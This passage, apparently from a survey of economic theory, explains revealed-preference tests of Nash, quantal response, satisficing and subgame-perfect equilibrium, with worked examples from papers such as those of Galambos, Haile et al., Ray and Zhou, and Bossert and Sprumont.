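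The existence of rationalising preferences is already a condition on the data, but Galambos calls it "utterly useless and uninformative" as an axiom of revealed preference. Economists want an equivalent condition in a simpler language, like the strong axiom for individual choice.

Even the strong axiom needs slightly more than first-order logic. No single first-order sentence forbids cycles of every length in finite data, which is why the axiom earlier took the form of an infinite list. For any first-order sentence, some very long chain of comparisons and some shorter chain with a separate long cycle either both satisfy it or both violate it. Adding transitive closure to the logic solves this problem. The transitive closure of a relation links x to y whenever a chain of steps in that relation leads from x to y. With this operation, the strong axiom becomes a single sentence: if x P y, no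 chain of comparisons leads from y back to x. I-Congruence uses the same operation, since W_i is the transitive closure of V_i.

A computer can check any condition of this kind in polynomial time, because it can test "for all" and "there is" by going through the items and can build the chains one link at a time. If such a condition characterised the exact reading for every collection of game forms, an NP-complete problem could be solved in polynomial time, so no such condition exists unless P = NP. Galambos adds that other inductive definitions, which build up a relation step by step as transitive closure does, would not help, because a computer can also check those in polynomial time.

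This result still allows some general characterisations. Galambos gave one in 2004 that derives comparisons from unchosen profiles as well as chosen ones, but it requires second-order logic. The result also does not apply to particular kinds of data, such as closed domains, for which a simple condition exists.

### Ruling out pure conflict with an incomplete record

Lee's test for zero-sum games uses the players' choices from every restricted form. In *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games*, Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2018) ask what an observer can learn about the players' payoffs from fewer choices. They adopt the membership reading with strict preferences and look for the simplest payoffs that fit the observed choices.

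Their measure of simplicity is rank, which is calculated from the table C = A + B, where A contains the first player's payoffs and B the second player's. A table has rank one if it isn't all zeros and each row and column can be given a number so that every entry is the product of its row's number and its column's number. The rank of the game is the smallest number of rank-one tables that add up to C. In a zero-sum game every entry of C is zero, so the rank is zero. Rank also affects how easily players could find an equilibrium, since computers can find mixed equilibria in polynomial time for games of rank zero or one.

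Two observations can be enough to rule out a zero-sum game. Suppose the players choose (U, L) from {U, D} × {L, R} on one day and (D, R) from the same form on another. The first player then prefers (U, L) to (D, L) and (D, R) to (U, R), and the second prefers (U, L) to (U, R) and (D, R) to (D, L). Adding the four inequalities between payoffs gives

C(U, L) + C(D, R) > C(U, R) + C(D, L).

Both sides would be zero in a zero-sum game. Rank one is enough, however. These payoffs fit, with the first player's written first:

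| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 2 | 7, 1 |
| D | 1, 7 | 8, 8 |

The sums are 4 and 8 in the first row and 8 and 16 in the second. Each sum is the product of a row value and a column value, where the values are 2 and 4 for both the rows and the columns.

This construction extends to larger forms. Suppose all the data come from one form and pass the test. No action can appear in two different observed profiles, so we can number the actions to make every observed profile a pair (i, i). If the first player's payoff is 2j² − (i − j)² and the second's is 2i² − (i − j)², each does best by matching the other's number. The payoffs add up to 4ij, so the game has rank one. With a small adjustment for actions that never appear in the data, the observed profiles are the only equilibria. Observations from a single form can therefore rule out pure conflict, but they can't show that the game has rank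 above one.

When the observer sees different forms, the way they overlap matters. Barman and colleagues say that two forms cross if they share a profile but neither contains the other, and they call the data laminar if no two forms cross. Suppose the data are laminar, with one observed choice from each form, and players who choose a profile in one form choose it again in any smaller observed form that contains it. This last requirement is the first part of Sprumont's contraction condition. Barman and colleagues prove that some zero-sum game then fits the data, with the observed profiles as the only equilibria of the observed forms. An experimenter who gives players a few actions and adds more in each round produces nested forms, so one choice per round can't rule out a zero-sum game if the choices meet that requirement.

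Their theorem also makes the exact test easy for laminar data with one choice per form, because only contraction needs to be checked. Barman and colleagues conclude that the difficulty Galambos found comes from forms that cross. The two larger forms in his four-choice example cross in column M, and the clause forms in his translation of 3SAT all overlap at (a₀, b₀).

Observing one choice from each form can be enough to rule out a zero-sum game when the forms cross. In the three-observation example, the players choose (U, L) from the full form and (D, R) from each of the lines {U, D} × {R} and {D} × {L, R}, which cross at (D, R). These choices reveal the same four preferences as the two observations of the full form, so they lead to the same inequality.

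Larger records can require a higher rank. Barman and colleagues divide a game with n actions for each player into 2 × 2 blocks. From each block, the players choose either the two profiles on one diagonal or the two on the other. By the inequality above, the choice of diagonal determines the sign of

C(top left) + C(bottom right) − C(top right) − C(bottom left).

These differences form an n/2 by n/2 table whose rank can't exceed that of C. Their signs can follow a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Every table with such a pattern of signs has rank at least √(n/2). With 128 actions for each player, the record contains two choices from each of 4,096 blocks, and any payoffs that fit it have rank at least eight. For individual choice, by contrast, Echenique, Golovin and Wierman had shown that if any utility function fits a consumer's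 choices, so does one that is easy to maximise.

Barman and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the rank the data can require when the observer sees one choice from each form. They consider the choices from all forms that cross another form, and count the rows and the columns that contain these choices. The smaller count is the crossing span, and any data that pass the test fit some game whose rank is no higher than this. In the three-observation example, both crossing forms have the same choice, (D, R), so the crossing span is one. Since the data rule out rank zero, the lowest possible rank is one. The upper and lower bounds are further apart for large games. When Barman and colleagues replace each pair of choices in the Hadamard record with three choices from crossing forms, the crossing span grows in proportion to n, but the rank they can prove necessary grows only as the square root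 of n.

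## Can equilibrium be tested when players randomise, err or settle for good enough?

On the membership reading, one change of action by a single player can refute equilibrium, even if that player chose at random, made a mistake or cared little which action they took. Each of these possibilities can be allowed for with a different, weaker theory of play, but weaker theories fit more behaviour, and one popular version fits almost any behaviour.

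### When players choose probabilities

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads half the time. A player who mixes in equilibrium must be indifferent between the actions they mix, because otherwise they would do better by dropping the worse one.

Demuynck and Lauwers (2005), in *Nash rationalizability of collective choice over lotteries*, extend Sprumont's approach to mixed strategies. They assume that the observer sees the probabilities themselves and that an experimenter can restrict them, for instance by requiring the second player to play L at most 35% of the time. Players now rank lotteries over strategy profiles. If the first player chooses U with probability 0.4 and the second chooses L with probability 0.3, the resulting lottery gives (U, L) with probability 0.12, (U, R) with 0.28, (D, L) with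 0.18 and (D, R) with 0.42.

Each player's ranking must be complete, transitive and independent. Independence means that if someone prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with a third lottery in the same proportion doesn't reverse the preference. Independence is the central assumption of expected utility theory, in which people attach a number to each result and maximise the average.

Independence lets the observer draw more conclusions from each choice. In the pure-strategy test, what a player does against L reveals nothing about that player's preferences against R. With independence, choices against two different mixtures of L and R can determine the preference against a third. Treat each lottery as a list of probabilities, and suppose a player has revealed that x₁ is at least as good as y₁, x₂ at least as good as y₂, and so on. The player must then also rank x at least as high as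 y whenever

x − y = β₁(x₁ − y₁) + … + βₘ(xₘ − yₘ)

for some positive weights β₁, …, βₘ.

For closed domains, on the exact reading, the theorem gives two conditions that together are necessary and sufficient for such rankings to exist. First, the players choose a profile from a form exactly when each player would also choose it on the line where only that player can move. The second condition extends Richter's congruence. If a player's revealed comparisons imply that x is at least as good as y, no choice may reveal that the player strictly prefers y to x. For pure strategies, where only transitivity matters, the two conditions are equivalent to Sprumont's.

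Demuynck and Lauwers illustrate the test with three observations. The first player can choose any mixture each time, while the second player's options vary:

| Permitted probability of L | Chosen probability of U | Chosen probability of L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.40 to 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| exactly 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first player could have chosen U with probability 0.3 in the first observation, 0.525 in the second and 0.2 in the third. Subtracting the lottery that each alternative would have produced from the one the players chose gives these differences:

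| Observation | (U, L) | (U, R) | (D, L) | (D, R) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.03 | 0.07 | −0.03 | −0.07 | 2 |
| Second | −0.0525 | −0.0725 | 0.0525 | 0.0725 | 4 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 1 |

With these weights, every column adds up to zero, so the first two comparisons imply the reverse of the third. That is, against an even mixture of L and R, playing U with probability 0.2 must be at least as good as playing it with probability 0.5. But 0.5 was the only probability the players chose, which on the exact reading reveals that they strictly prefer it. The data are therefore inconsistent with equilibrium among players who satisfy independence.

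A shorter argument reaches the same contradiction. The first player's expected gain from playing U instead of D is linear in the probability of L. A player who freely mixes when that probability is 0.3 and when it is 0.42 must have zero gain at both points, and a straight line that is zero at two points is zero everywhere. So the player is always indifferent and should have accepted every mixture in the third observation. That observation fails even by itself, because anyone willing to mix U and D against a fixed opponent would be equally happy with any other mixture.

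All of these refutations depend on the exact reading. On the membership reading, complete indifference would explain any observed choices, and the analyst can't exclude it by requiring strict preferences, because a player who strictly prefers one action to another doesn't mix the two. The linear program of Barman and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring only that players strictly prefer the actions they use to those they never use.

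An experimenter could observe the probabilities directly by asking subjects to submit them and letting a computer draw the actions, but other observers see only the actions. Demuynck and Lauwers suggest repeating the game and estimating the probabilities, though the test may then reject a true hypothesis by chance. In the example, an estimated probability of 0.42 after 100 plays has a standard error of about 0.05, so the observer couldn't reliably distinguish it from 0.5. Alternatively, the observer could infer only that, if a player takes action a, some permitted mixture that includes a is at least as good as every mixture without it. Demuynck and Lauwers expect this condition to rule out very little.

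A test may also fail because the players violate independence, as many people do in the lottery choices known as the Allais paradox. Demuynck and Lauwers propose giving subjects such choices first and testing equilibrium only among those who satisfy independence.

### Errors that can explain any behaviour

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995 for players who try to choose the best action but sometimes miss. Write ūᵢⱼ for player i's expected payoff from action j, given how often the others play each of their actions. The player picks the action with the highest value of

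ūᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ,

where εᵢⱼ is a random error that averages zero. The error may be a miscalculation or some part of the payoff that the analyst doesn't know about. Either way, it makes the player's choice random. In equilibrium the probabilities are consistent with each other, so that if everyone correctly anticipates how often the others take each action, their noisy choices reproduce those same frequencies.

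Most applications use the logit form, in which player i chooses action j with probability

pᵢⱼ = exp(λūᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λūᵢₖ).

At λ = 0 the player chooses completely at random. As λ grows, mistakes become rarer and play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

The earlier tests left preferences open and assumed that choices were exact. Here the analyst takes the payoffs from the money at stake and leaves the errors open. Quantal response equilibrium matched laboratory data so well that some economists proposed that it replace Nash equilibrium as the standard benchmark. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, asked how much a good fit shows. They proved that for any game with finitely many actions, and any behaviour that gives every action positive probability, there are error distributions that make that behaviour a quantal response equilibrium.

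For example, suppose a player earns €1 less on average from action 1 than from action 2, yet chooses action 1 in 90% of plays. Let action 2 have no error, and let the error on action 1 be +€1.50 with probability 0.9 and −€13.50 with probability 0.1. This error averages zero, and nine times in ten it makes the worse action look better. The analyst can construct errors in this way for every player, taking the observed frequencies of that player's opponents as given, and the observed frequencies then form an equilibrium.

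Haile and colleagues prove the same result even when every action's error has the same distribution, as long as the errors can be correlated. In the example, suppose the error on action 2 is equally likely to fall anywhere between −€10 and €10. The error on action 1 is €2 higher, unless that would put it above €10, in which case it is €18 lower. Both errors are then uniform between −€10 and €10, and action 1 still looks better 90% of the time.

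A good fit in a single game is therefore evidence only to the extent that the analyst restricted the errors beforehand. The logit form is restrictive in many games, but not all. Haile and colleagues discuss a game with three actions per player, one of them so unattractive that almost nobody should take it. Logit errors can produce essentially any split between the other two, as long as the equilibrium action is at least as common as the alternative. Analysts also often estimate a new λ for each version of a game, which makes the theory even easier to fit.

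If the analyst also does not know the payoffs, and restricts the errors only in one of these two ways, they cannot infer anything about the payoffs from behaviour in one game. Anyone who uses quantal response to infer payoffs must therefore assume more about the errors.

### Restrictions that make the theory testable

Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Palfrey responded to an early version of this result with regular quantal response equilibrium. They restrict how choice probabilities depend on expected payoffs, rather than describing the errors. Every action must have a positive probability, and the probabilities must change smoothly with payoffs. An action must become more likely when only its own expected payoff rises, and better actions must be more likely than worse ones. The last requirement, monotonicity, is easy to check in a single game. The player who chose the worse action 90% of the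 time violates it.

Haile and colleagues instead consider what they call invariance, the assumption that a player's errors have the same distribution across games, whatever the payoffs are. If the player in the example faced a game where action 1 was only €0.50 worse, every error that led them to choose it before would do so again, so its share could not fall below 90%. With more actions, the analyst compares two games and ranks a player's actions by how much their expected payoffs rose from one to the other. For any number k, the combined share of the top k actions can't fall.

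Invariance fails if people make larger errors, or take more care, when more money is at stake. Haile and colleagues therefore suggest the weaker assumption that a player's errors don't depend on the other players' payoffs. An experimenter can then change only the opponent's payoffs and check whether the player responds to the opponent's new behaviour in the right direction.

They also describe a test that removes actions, as Sprumont's does. Suppose someone chooses an item 30% of the time from the full menu, 40% when a second item is missing, and 45% when a third is missing instead. If the errors stay the same, the share with both missing must be at least 40 + 45 − 30 = 55%. Conditions like this, which use the Block–Marschak polynomials, characterise this type of random choice for one person. In a game, however, removing one player's action may change how the opponent plays, and so change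 the expected payoffs. Haile and colleagues propose pairing the player with an opponent whose payoffs don't depend on what the player does, so that the opponent has no reason to react.

Velez and Brown (2019), in *The paradox of monotone structural QRE*, object to combining monotonicity with errors added to payoffs. When a player has three or more actions, this combination excludes some behaviour in which better actions are always more common. In a version of their example, the second player always earns more from b₁ and plays it 99% of the time. The first player's payoffs and choices are:

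| First player's action | Payoff against b₁ | Payoff against b₂ | Expected payoff | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 5 | 1 | 4.96 | 3% |
| a₂ | 5 | 2 | 4.97 | 35% |
| a₃ | 5 | 4 | 4.99 | 62% |

The order of the shares matches the order of the payoffs, but no errors that guarantee monotonicity in every game can produce a share above one third for a₂. To see why, suppose a small, a medium and a large error fall on the three actions in random order. This gives six equally likely cases:

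- In two cases a₃ gets the large error and wins.
- In one case a₁ gets the large error and a₃ the medium one, so a₃ beats a₂.
- In one case a₂ gets the large error and a₃ the small one, so a₂ may win.
- In one case a₂ gets the large error and a₃ the medium one. Then a₂ wins only if these errors differ by more than 0.02, which is a₃'s lead over a₂.
- In one case a₁ gets the large error and a₂ the medium one. Then a₂ wins only if these errors differ by less than 0.01, which is a₂'s lead over a₁.

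The last two conditions can't both hold, so a₂ wins at most two cases out of six. Velez and Brown prove the same limit for all error distributions that guarantee monotonicity. Rejecting this form of the theory therefore doesn't show that players fail to favour better actions. The assumption that errors add to payoffs may be wrong instead.

Velez and Brown's (2019) companion paper, *Empirical equilibrium*, works directly with the observable property, weak payoff monotonicity. Under it, a player takes one action more often than another only if its expected payoff is strictly higher, and an analyst can test this with finite data. Velez and Brown show that such behaviour can approach exactly the Nash equilibria that regular quantal response equilibria approach as players become better at maximising. A mixed Nash equilibrium with unequal probabilities itself violates monotonicity, because the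 player is indifferent between actions of unequal frequency, so confirming monotonicity is not the same as confirming Nash equilibrium.

### Fixing each action's errors in advance

Gui and Taşkesen (2025), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, restrict the errors in another way. Their example is a shop that sets one price at a time. Over many weeks it can learn how uncertain its profit is at each price, but it can't learn how the errors for different prices move together, because it never sees what another price would have earned in the same week. In their theory, a player who lacks this information considers a set of possible joint distributions of the errors and adopts the most optimistic one, which gives the best available action the highest perceived payoff on average. The player then chooses as in quantal response equilibrium.

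Gui and Taşkesen prove that if the analyst may choose the players' sets of beliefs freely, the theory fits any behaviour in which every action has positive probability, as Haile and colleagues found for unrestricted errors. They also prove that some behaviour contradicts the theory if the analyst fixes the distribution of each action's error and leaves only the correlation between errors open. Optimism then determines the correlation, so the player's choice probabilities follow from the expected payoffs.

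Suppose each error is uniformly distributed between −€2 and €2. With two actions, the theory then predicts that a player chooses the worse one with a probability of one half minus one eighth of the difference in expected payoff in euros. The player should choose an action that is €1 worse 37.5% of the time, so choosing it 90% of the time contradicts the theory.

The second result depends on fixing the distributions before looking at the choices. An analyst who can shift the centre of each uniform distribution afterwards can fit any set of positive probabilities. An experimenter can avoid this by estimating the distributions in one set of games and testing the theory in another.

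The theory's predictions also differ from logit's when actions are added. In one of Gui and Taşkesen's examples, a traveller values a train at 1 and each of several identical buses at 0.9. With 100 buses and logit errors with λ = 1, the traveller takes the train about 1% of the time, because every extra bus takes a share of the choices. With uniform errors over a range one unit wide, the figure is about 11%, and it stays above 10% however many buses there are. So far Gui and Taşkesen have compared the theories only in simulations.

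### An experiment with four card games

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, turned the idea of constant errors across games into a statistical test and ran it in a laboratory. They don't assume a particular error distribution, only that it stays the same when payoffs change. For a player in games A and B, write uⱼ for the expected payoff from action j and πⱼ for its probability. The theory then implies

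Σⱼ (uⱼᴮ − uⱼᴬ)(πⱼᴮ − πⱼᴬ) ≥ 0,

which means that, on balance, probability must move towards the actions whose payoffs improved. With more than two actions, comparing pairs of games isn't enough. Similar inequalities apply to cycles of three or more games, much as the strong axiom applies to cycles of more than two choices.

The 96 subjects were undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine. They played four versions of a game in which a row player and a column player each pick one of three cards, 1, 2 or J. In the first version, the row player earns 30 points and the column player 10 if the cards are 1 and 2 in either order, or both J. Otherwise the row player earns 10 and the column player 30. The other three versions change only the row player's payoffs. One group played games 1 and 2, another played games 2 and 3, and a third played all four, with 10 or 20 rounds of each game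 and a new random opponent every round. Four games provide 20 distinct cycles, and each cycle gives one inequality per role, for a total of 40.

For the pooled data, Melo and colleagues clearly reject quantal response equilibrium. The choice frequencies they report show where the trouble lies. Game 4 differs from game 1 only in that the row player earns 20 points instead of 10 when both pick card 1. The row players' expected payoffs, calculated from the column players' actual choices, changed like this:

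| Row player's card | Expected payoff, game 1 | Share, game 1 | Expected payoff, game 4 | Share, game 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 27.3% | 17.8 | 47.3% |
| 2 | 16.5 | 34.9% | 19.7 | 22.0% |
| J | 17.3 | 37.8% | 17.3 | 30.7% |

Card 2's expected payoff rose most, yet the row players chose it over a third less often. Perhaps they noticed the higher prize for card 1 but not how the column players had reacted to it. The column players chose card 1 almost half the time in game 4, which made card 2 the row player's best reply. In the pooled frequencies, the row players violate all three two-game inequalities that involve game 4, while the column players satisfy all six of theirs. The choices also don't match Nash equilibrium, in which row players would choose each card a third of the time in all four games.

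Melo and colleagues also tested subjects individually, and could not reject the theory for more than half of them. This is only limited support, because the test worked well in simulations with at least 250 rounds of each game, whereas each subject played only 10 or 20. Most of the inequalities also require games that the first two groups never played. The test assumes that subjects are not averse to risk, that their errors do not change with the payoffs, and that all groups settle on the same equilibrium, so the rejection for the pooled data could reflect a failure of any of these assumptions.

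### Settling for one of the best few actions

The third weaker theory uses rankings again instead of probabilities. Herbert Simon used the word "satisfice" for choosing an option that is good enough without being sure it is the best. In *Satisficing Equilibrium* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2026), each player i has a number kᵢ and takes one of their kᵢ best actions, given what the others do. If every kᵢ is 1, this is a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. A player might settle for the second-best action after considering only some of the options, or after searching a list and stopping early, and choices alone can't distinguish these explanations.

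The test uses the membership reading with strict preferences and, like the test for Nash equilibrium, divides into a separate check for each player and each profile of the others' actions. For a given k, we run each check by building the player's ranking from the bottom up. An action can take the lowest free place if, whenever the player chose it, at most k − 1 of the other available actions were still unranked. If we can place every action this way, the choices fit. If we reach a point where no remaining action meets the condition, no ranking fits, because in any ranking that did, the lowest of the remaining actions would meet it. When k = 1, this procedure is the earlier search for cycles.

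Suppose that against L, the first player chooses U from {U, M, D} on one day, M from the same set on another, and D from {M, D} on a third. The first two choices rule out k = 1. All three fit k = 2 if U and M are ranked above D, in either order. D can be ranked last because the player chose it from a set of only two actions. If the player had also chosen D from the full set, the smallest possible k would be 3.

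Pradelski and Tarbush prove that a computer can run the test and find each player's smallest k in polynomial time. The smallest k measures how far a player's choices are from what Nash equilibrium requires, and an experimenter could check whether it rises as games become more complicated or falls as players gain experience. If a player always chooses from the same set, the smallest k is the largest number of different actions the player took against any one combination of the other players' actions.

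Comparing these numbers takes some care. Choices from two actions can never require a k above 2, so k = 2 means little if every game form gives the player only two actions. New observations can raise the smallest k but never lower it, so a player who appears in more games may look less rational. As with the test for Nash equilibrium, a player who responds perfectly to a mistaken prediction looks the same as one who settles for less than the best.

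The measure also ignores how much a player loses by not taking the best action. In the 11–20 game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. If both ask for 20, each takes their second-best action but gives up 19 shekels, because asking for 19 would have earned 39. If one asks for 12 and the other for 11, the player asking for 11 is doing as well as possible. The player asking for 12 loses only 8 shekels by not asking for 20, but has chosen their ninth-best action. The game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, and the profiles closest to one in money are far from it in rank. Arad and Rubinstein's subjects mostly asked for high amounts, which is consistent with values of k up to 4.

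A theory that allows second-best actions still excludes most profiles in large games. If ten players have ten actions each and strict preferences, the probability that they all take one of their two best actions in a randomly chosen profile is (2/10)¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Equilibria of this kind also exist more often than Nash equilibria in pure strategies. When there are many players with random preferences, only about 63% of games have a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, but nearly all have a profile where one player takes a best or second-best action and everyone else takes the best.

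Pradelski and Tarbush know of no existing data suited to their revealed-preference test. An experimenter could instead use money to fix the players' preferences, but the experiments they reviewed gave players too few actions for k to vary much.

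## What can be tested when players move in turn?

In many games one player moves first and the next sees that move before replying. Suppose a newcomer decides whether to enter a market and, if it enters, the incumbent decides whether to share the market or start a price war. This game form is a tree with two forks and three paths, Out, Share and War. Suppose also that the newcomer prefers Share to Out and Out to War, and that the incumbent prefers Share to War. Backward induction starts at the last fork. The incumbent would share there, so the newcomer enters. There is also a Nash equilibrium in which the newcomer stays out because the incumbent plans a price war. This plan doesn't hurt the incumbent, which never has to carry it out. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such empty threats by requiring each player's plan to be best from every fork onwards, including forks that play never reaches.

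If a tree is finite and no player is indifferent between two paths, backward induction gives exactly one result. Unlike matching pennies, every such game therefore has a pure equilibrium that can be found by backward induction, and the membership and exact readings coincide. But an observer sees only the path the players take, not their full plans. When the newcomer stays out, the observer doesn't learn what the incumbent would have done. Ray and Snyder (2003) point out in *Observable Implications of Nash and Subgame-Perfect Behavior in Extensive Games* that Sprumont's conditions for simultaneous games therefore can't be applied directly to trees.

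### Three conditions on the paths players take

Ray and Zhou assume that the observer knows the tree and who moves at each fork. The observer also sees which path the players take in the full tree and in every restricted tree, which is what remains after deleting some of the paths. A ban on price wars, for example, leaves only Share and Out. When two paths remain, the player who moves where they separate decides between them, and so reveals a preference. Play fits subgame-perfect equilibrium with strict preferences exactly when it meets three conditions:

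- Acyclicity: no player's revealed preferences form a cycle.
- Internal consistency: if the players take a path in some tree, they also take it when play starts at a later fork on that path.
- Subgame consistency: suppose that from some fork the players follow path u, and that they would have followed v if the player there had taken a different branch. Then they take u when only u and v are available.

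The table shows four possible records for the entry game.

| Paths available | Empty threat | Unexplained refusal | Reversal | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out, Share, War | Out | Out | Share | Out |
| Share, War | Share | Share | War | War |
| Share, Out | Share | Share | Share | Share |
| War, Out | Out | War | Out | Out |

The "Empty threat" record violates subgame consistency because the newcomer chooses Out in the full game, even though the newcomer prefers Share to Out and the incumbent shares when the newcomer has to enter. The "Reversal" record violates internal consistency because the incumbent shares after the newcomer chooses to enter but starts a price war when the newcomer has to enter.

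The "Cycle" record meets all three conditions if two firms make the decisions. The incumbent prefers War to Share, so entry would lead to War. The newcomer prefers Share to Out and Out to War, so it is right to stay out. If one person decided at both forks, that person would have to prefer War to Share, Share to Out, and Out to War, which violates acyclicity. The observer therefore needs to know which player decides at each fork.

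To prove that the conditions are sufficient, Ray and Zhou extend each player's revealed preferences to a complete ranking. If the observed play were not an equilibrium under these rankings, some player could gain by changing a single move. But subgame consistency implies that this player has revealed a preference for the observed path over the one that would follow the change.

The test needs a lot of data. A tree with ten paths has 1,023 restricted trees, including the full tree. The 45 trees with two paths reveal every preference that matters, and under the theory they determine what the players do in the 968 larger trees. Ray and Zhou leave open whether their conditions are still sufficient when the observer has seen only some of the trees.

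The test also assumes that deleting a path doesn't change how players rank the others. Weibull cites bargaining experiments that cast doubt on this assumption. If a responder rejects a 10% offer only when the proposer could have split the money equally, a proposer who expects this will split equally. This produces the "Empty threat" record, with the equal split in place of Out, acceptance in place of Share and rejection in place of War, even though the responder would carry out the threat.

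### Was it at least a Nash equilibrium?

Ray and Snyder give a separate condition for Nash equilibrium, on the membership reading. For each observed path, there must be a set of plans, one for each player, that together would produce it. If a player could have reached another path by changing only their own plan, the players must also take the observed path when only those two paths are available.

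The "Empty threat" record passes the first condition because, if the incumbent plans a price war, the newcomer can only choose between War and Out, and it has revealed a preference for Out. The "Unexplained refusal" record fails because the newcomer prefers both Share and War to Out, so it would do better to enter whatever the incumbent planned. A second condition, close to subgame consistency, excludes empty threats. An observer who applies both conditions can tell whether play fits subgame-perfect equilibrium, only Nash equilibrium, or neither.

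Sometimes the test also identifies who was inconsistent. In "Unexplained refusal" it must be the newcomer. In "Empty threat" it could be either firm, as Ray and Snyder note. The newcomer may have been wrong to expect a price war, or the incumbent may have intended one, even though it chose otherwise when the newcomer had to enter.

### Testing one player when others may be irrational

A test of all the players together fails if any one of them is inconsistent, and players can be inconsistent even when the prizes are large. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* uses more than 40 years of data from the American game show *The Price Is Right*, in which contestants move in turn. The contestants systematically depart from subgame-perfect equilibrium, and many seem to think only about beating the next contestant.

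Nishimura (2021), in *Revealed Preferences of Individual Players in Sequential Games*, asks whether one player is rational when the others may not be. Here, a rational player correctly predicts how the others will respond to each possible move, even if those responses are irrational, and chooses the move that leads to the best result.

In one of Nishimura's examples, a seller decides whether to enter a market where a buyer can then choose among up to three products. The seller makes x, a competitor makes y, and z is a decoy that the buyer takes only if nothing else is available. The buyer chooses y over x when only those two are on sale, but chooses x when z is there too. No ranking of the products fits these choices, so the record fails Ray and Zhou's test. But the seller, who profits only if the buyer takes x, responds correctly to the buyer's behavior by entering when all three products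 are available and staying out when z is missing.

An observer can establish this without knowing the seller's preferences in advance. When a tree has only two paths and they begin with different moves by the seller, the seller alone determines the result. The seller enters if x would be the only product and stays out if y would be, so the seller prefers selling x to staying out, and staying out to selling y. The seller therefore prefers selling x to selling y, despite never choosing between products. The observer cannot tell how the seller ranks y against z, because the seller prefers staying out to selling either.

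The observer then compares these preferences with the seller's choices in larger trees, using the buyer's observed behaviour after entry as the seller's prediction. Nishimura proves that some preferences make the first player rational exactly when three axioms hold:

- The players follow a path in a tree exactly when they also follow it after deleting all but one of the first player's alternative moves, whichever alternative remains.
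- When the first player has two possible moves, take a path that the others would follow after one of them. The players avoid it in the full tree exactly when the first player prefers every path that could follow the other move.
- Suppose the first player is willing to choose a move that guarantees a certain path. If another move guarantees a path that the player has revealed to be at least as good, through comparisons with a third path, the player is also willing to choose that move when it replaces the original one.

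The same axioms apply to a player at any later decision point if the observer considers only what follows. In games with a fixed last move, play fits subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when the axioms hold at every decision point. If the same person moves at several points, the preferences revealed at those points must also be consistent with each other.

Like the tests for simultaneous games, this one can't distinguish bad choices from bad predictions about other players. A player with consistent preferences may fail it by looking only one opponent ahead, as many contestants on *The Price Is Right* seem to do.

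### When the observer can't see the tree

All these tests require the observer to know the tree. An outsider may see only which results were possible and which one occurred, as when a committee announces a decision but not how it reached it. Bossert and Sprumont (2013), in *Every Choice Function is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable*, prove that such data cannot refute backward induction. Whatever single result the group chooses from each set of possible results, there is one tree, with fixed strict preferences for the players, that produces all the choices.

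Consider a group that chooses tea over coffee, tea over juice and coffee over juice, but picks juice when all three are available. Juice loses every comparison with another drink and still wins from the full menu. Bossert and Sprumont give a tree that produces these choices, and a slightly simpler one also works. It needs only two people with opposite rankings. Ann ranks tea above juice and juice above coffee, while Ben ranks coffee above juice and juice above tea. Ann moves first and goes left or right:

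- If Ann goes left, Ben chooses tea or coffee.
- If Ann goes right, Ben either takes juice or lets Ann choose tea or coffee.

Removing a drink from the menu removes it everywhere in the tree, and a player with only one option left has to take it.

| Drinks available | Result if Ann goes left | Result if Ann goes right | Ann's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee, juice | Coffee | Juice | Juice |
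| Tea, coffee | Coffee | Tea | Tea |
| Tea, juice | Tea | Juice | Tea |
| Coffee, juice | Coffee | Coffee | Coffee |

With all three drinks available, Ben takes juice on the right because Ann would otherwise choose tea. Ann goes right because she prefers juice to the coffee Ben would choose on the left. Without juice, Ben has to let Ann decide on the right, so she gets tea.

For larger menus, Bossert and Sprumont start from a ranking of the alternatives and count the exceptional menus, where the group doesn't choose the top-ranked item. If there are none, a single player with that ranking explains every choice. If there is one, they construct a suitable tree directly. If there are more, they take two of them, C₁ and C₂. One tree reproduces every observed choice except the one from C₁, where it gives the top-ranked item. Another does the same for C₂. Each tree has one fewer exceptional menu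 to explain, so the proof obtains it by induction on the number of such menus.

A new first player then chooses between the two trees, which give the same item on every menu except C₁ and C₂. On those two menus, one tree gives the observed choice and the other gives the top-ranked item, so the new player only has to prefer the observed choice to the top-ranked item on both. These preferences would conflict only if the choice from C₁ were the top-ranked item in C₂ and the choice from C₂ were the top-ranked item in C₁. That is impossible, because each choice would then be below the other in the ranking.

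*Every choice correspondence is backwards-induction rationalizable* (Rehbeck, 2014) extends the result to groups that may choose several alternatives from a menu, by allowing players to be indifferent. *Every random choice rule is backwards-induction rationalizable* (Li and Tang, 2017) extends it to random choices by players whose preferences are random.

### A little knowledge of the tree

The tree for Ann and Ben depends on tea and coffee each appearing in two places. In *Rationalizability of choice functions by game trees*, Xu and Zhou (2007) study unknown trees in which each alternative appears at exactly one end point. This restriction makes backward induction refutable again.

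Apesteguia and Ballester (2012), in *Choice by Sequential Procedures*, show that choices from such trees can be reproduced by comparing alternatives in pairs and discarding the loser each time. Their version is slightly more permissive than Xu and Zhou's because it allows a player's preferences to contain cycles. This process never selects an alternative that loses to every other one, so no tree of this kind explains the group that chose juice. If one alternative beats all the others, it must win. Cycles are still possible, since the winner may depend on which pair is compared first.

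With three possible results, we can measure how much each piece of knowledge matters by counting records. A record contains one choice from the full set and one from each of the three pairs, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible records.

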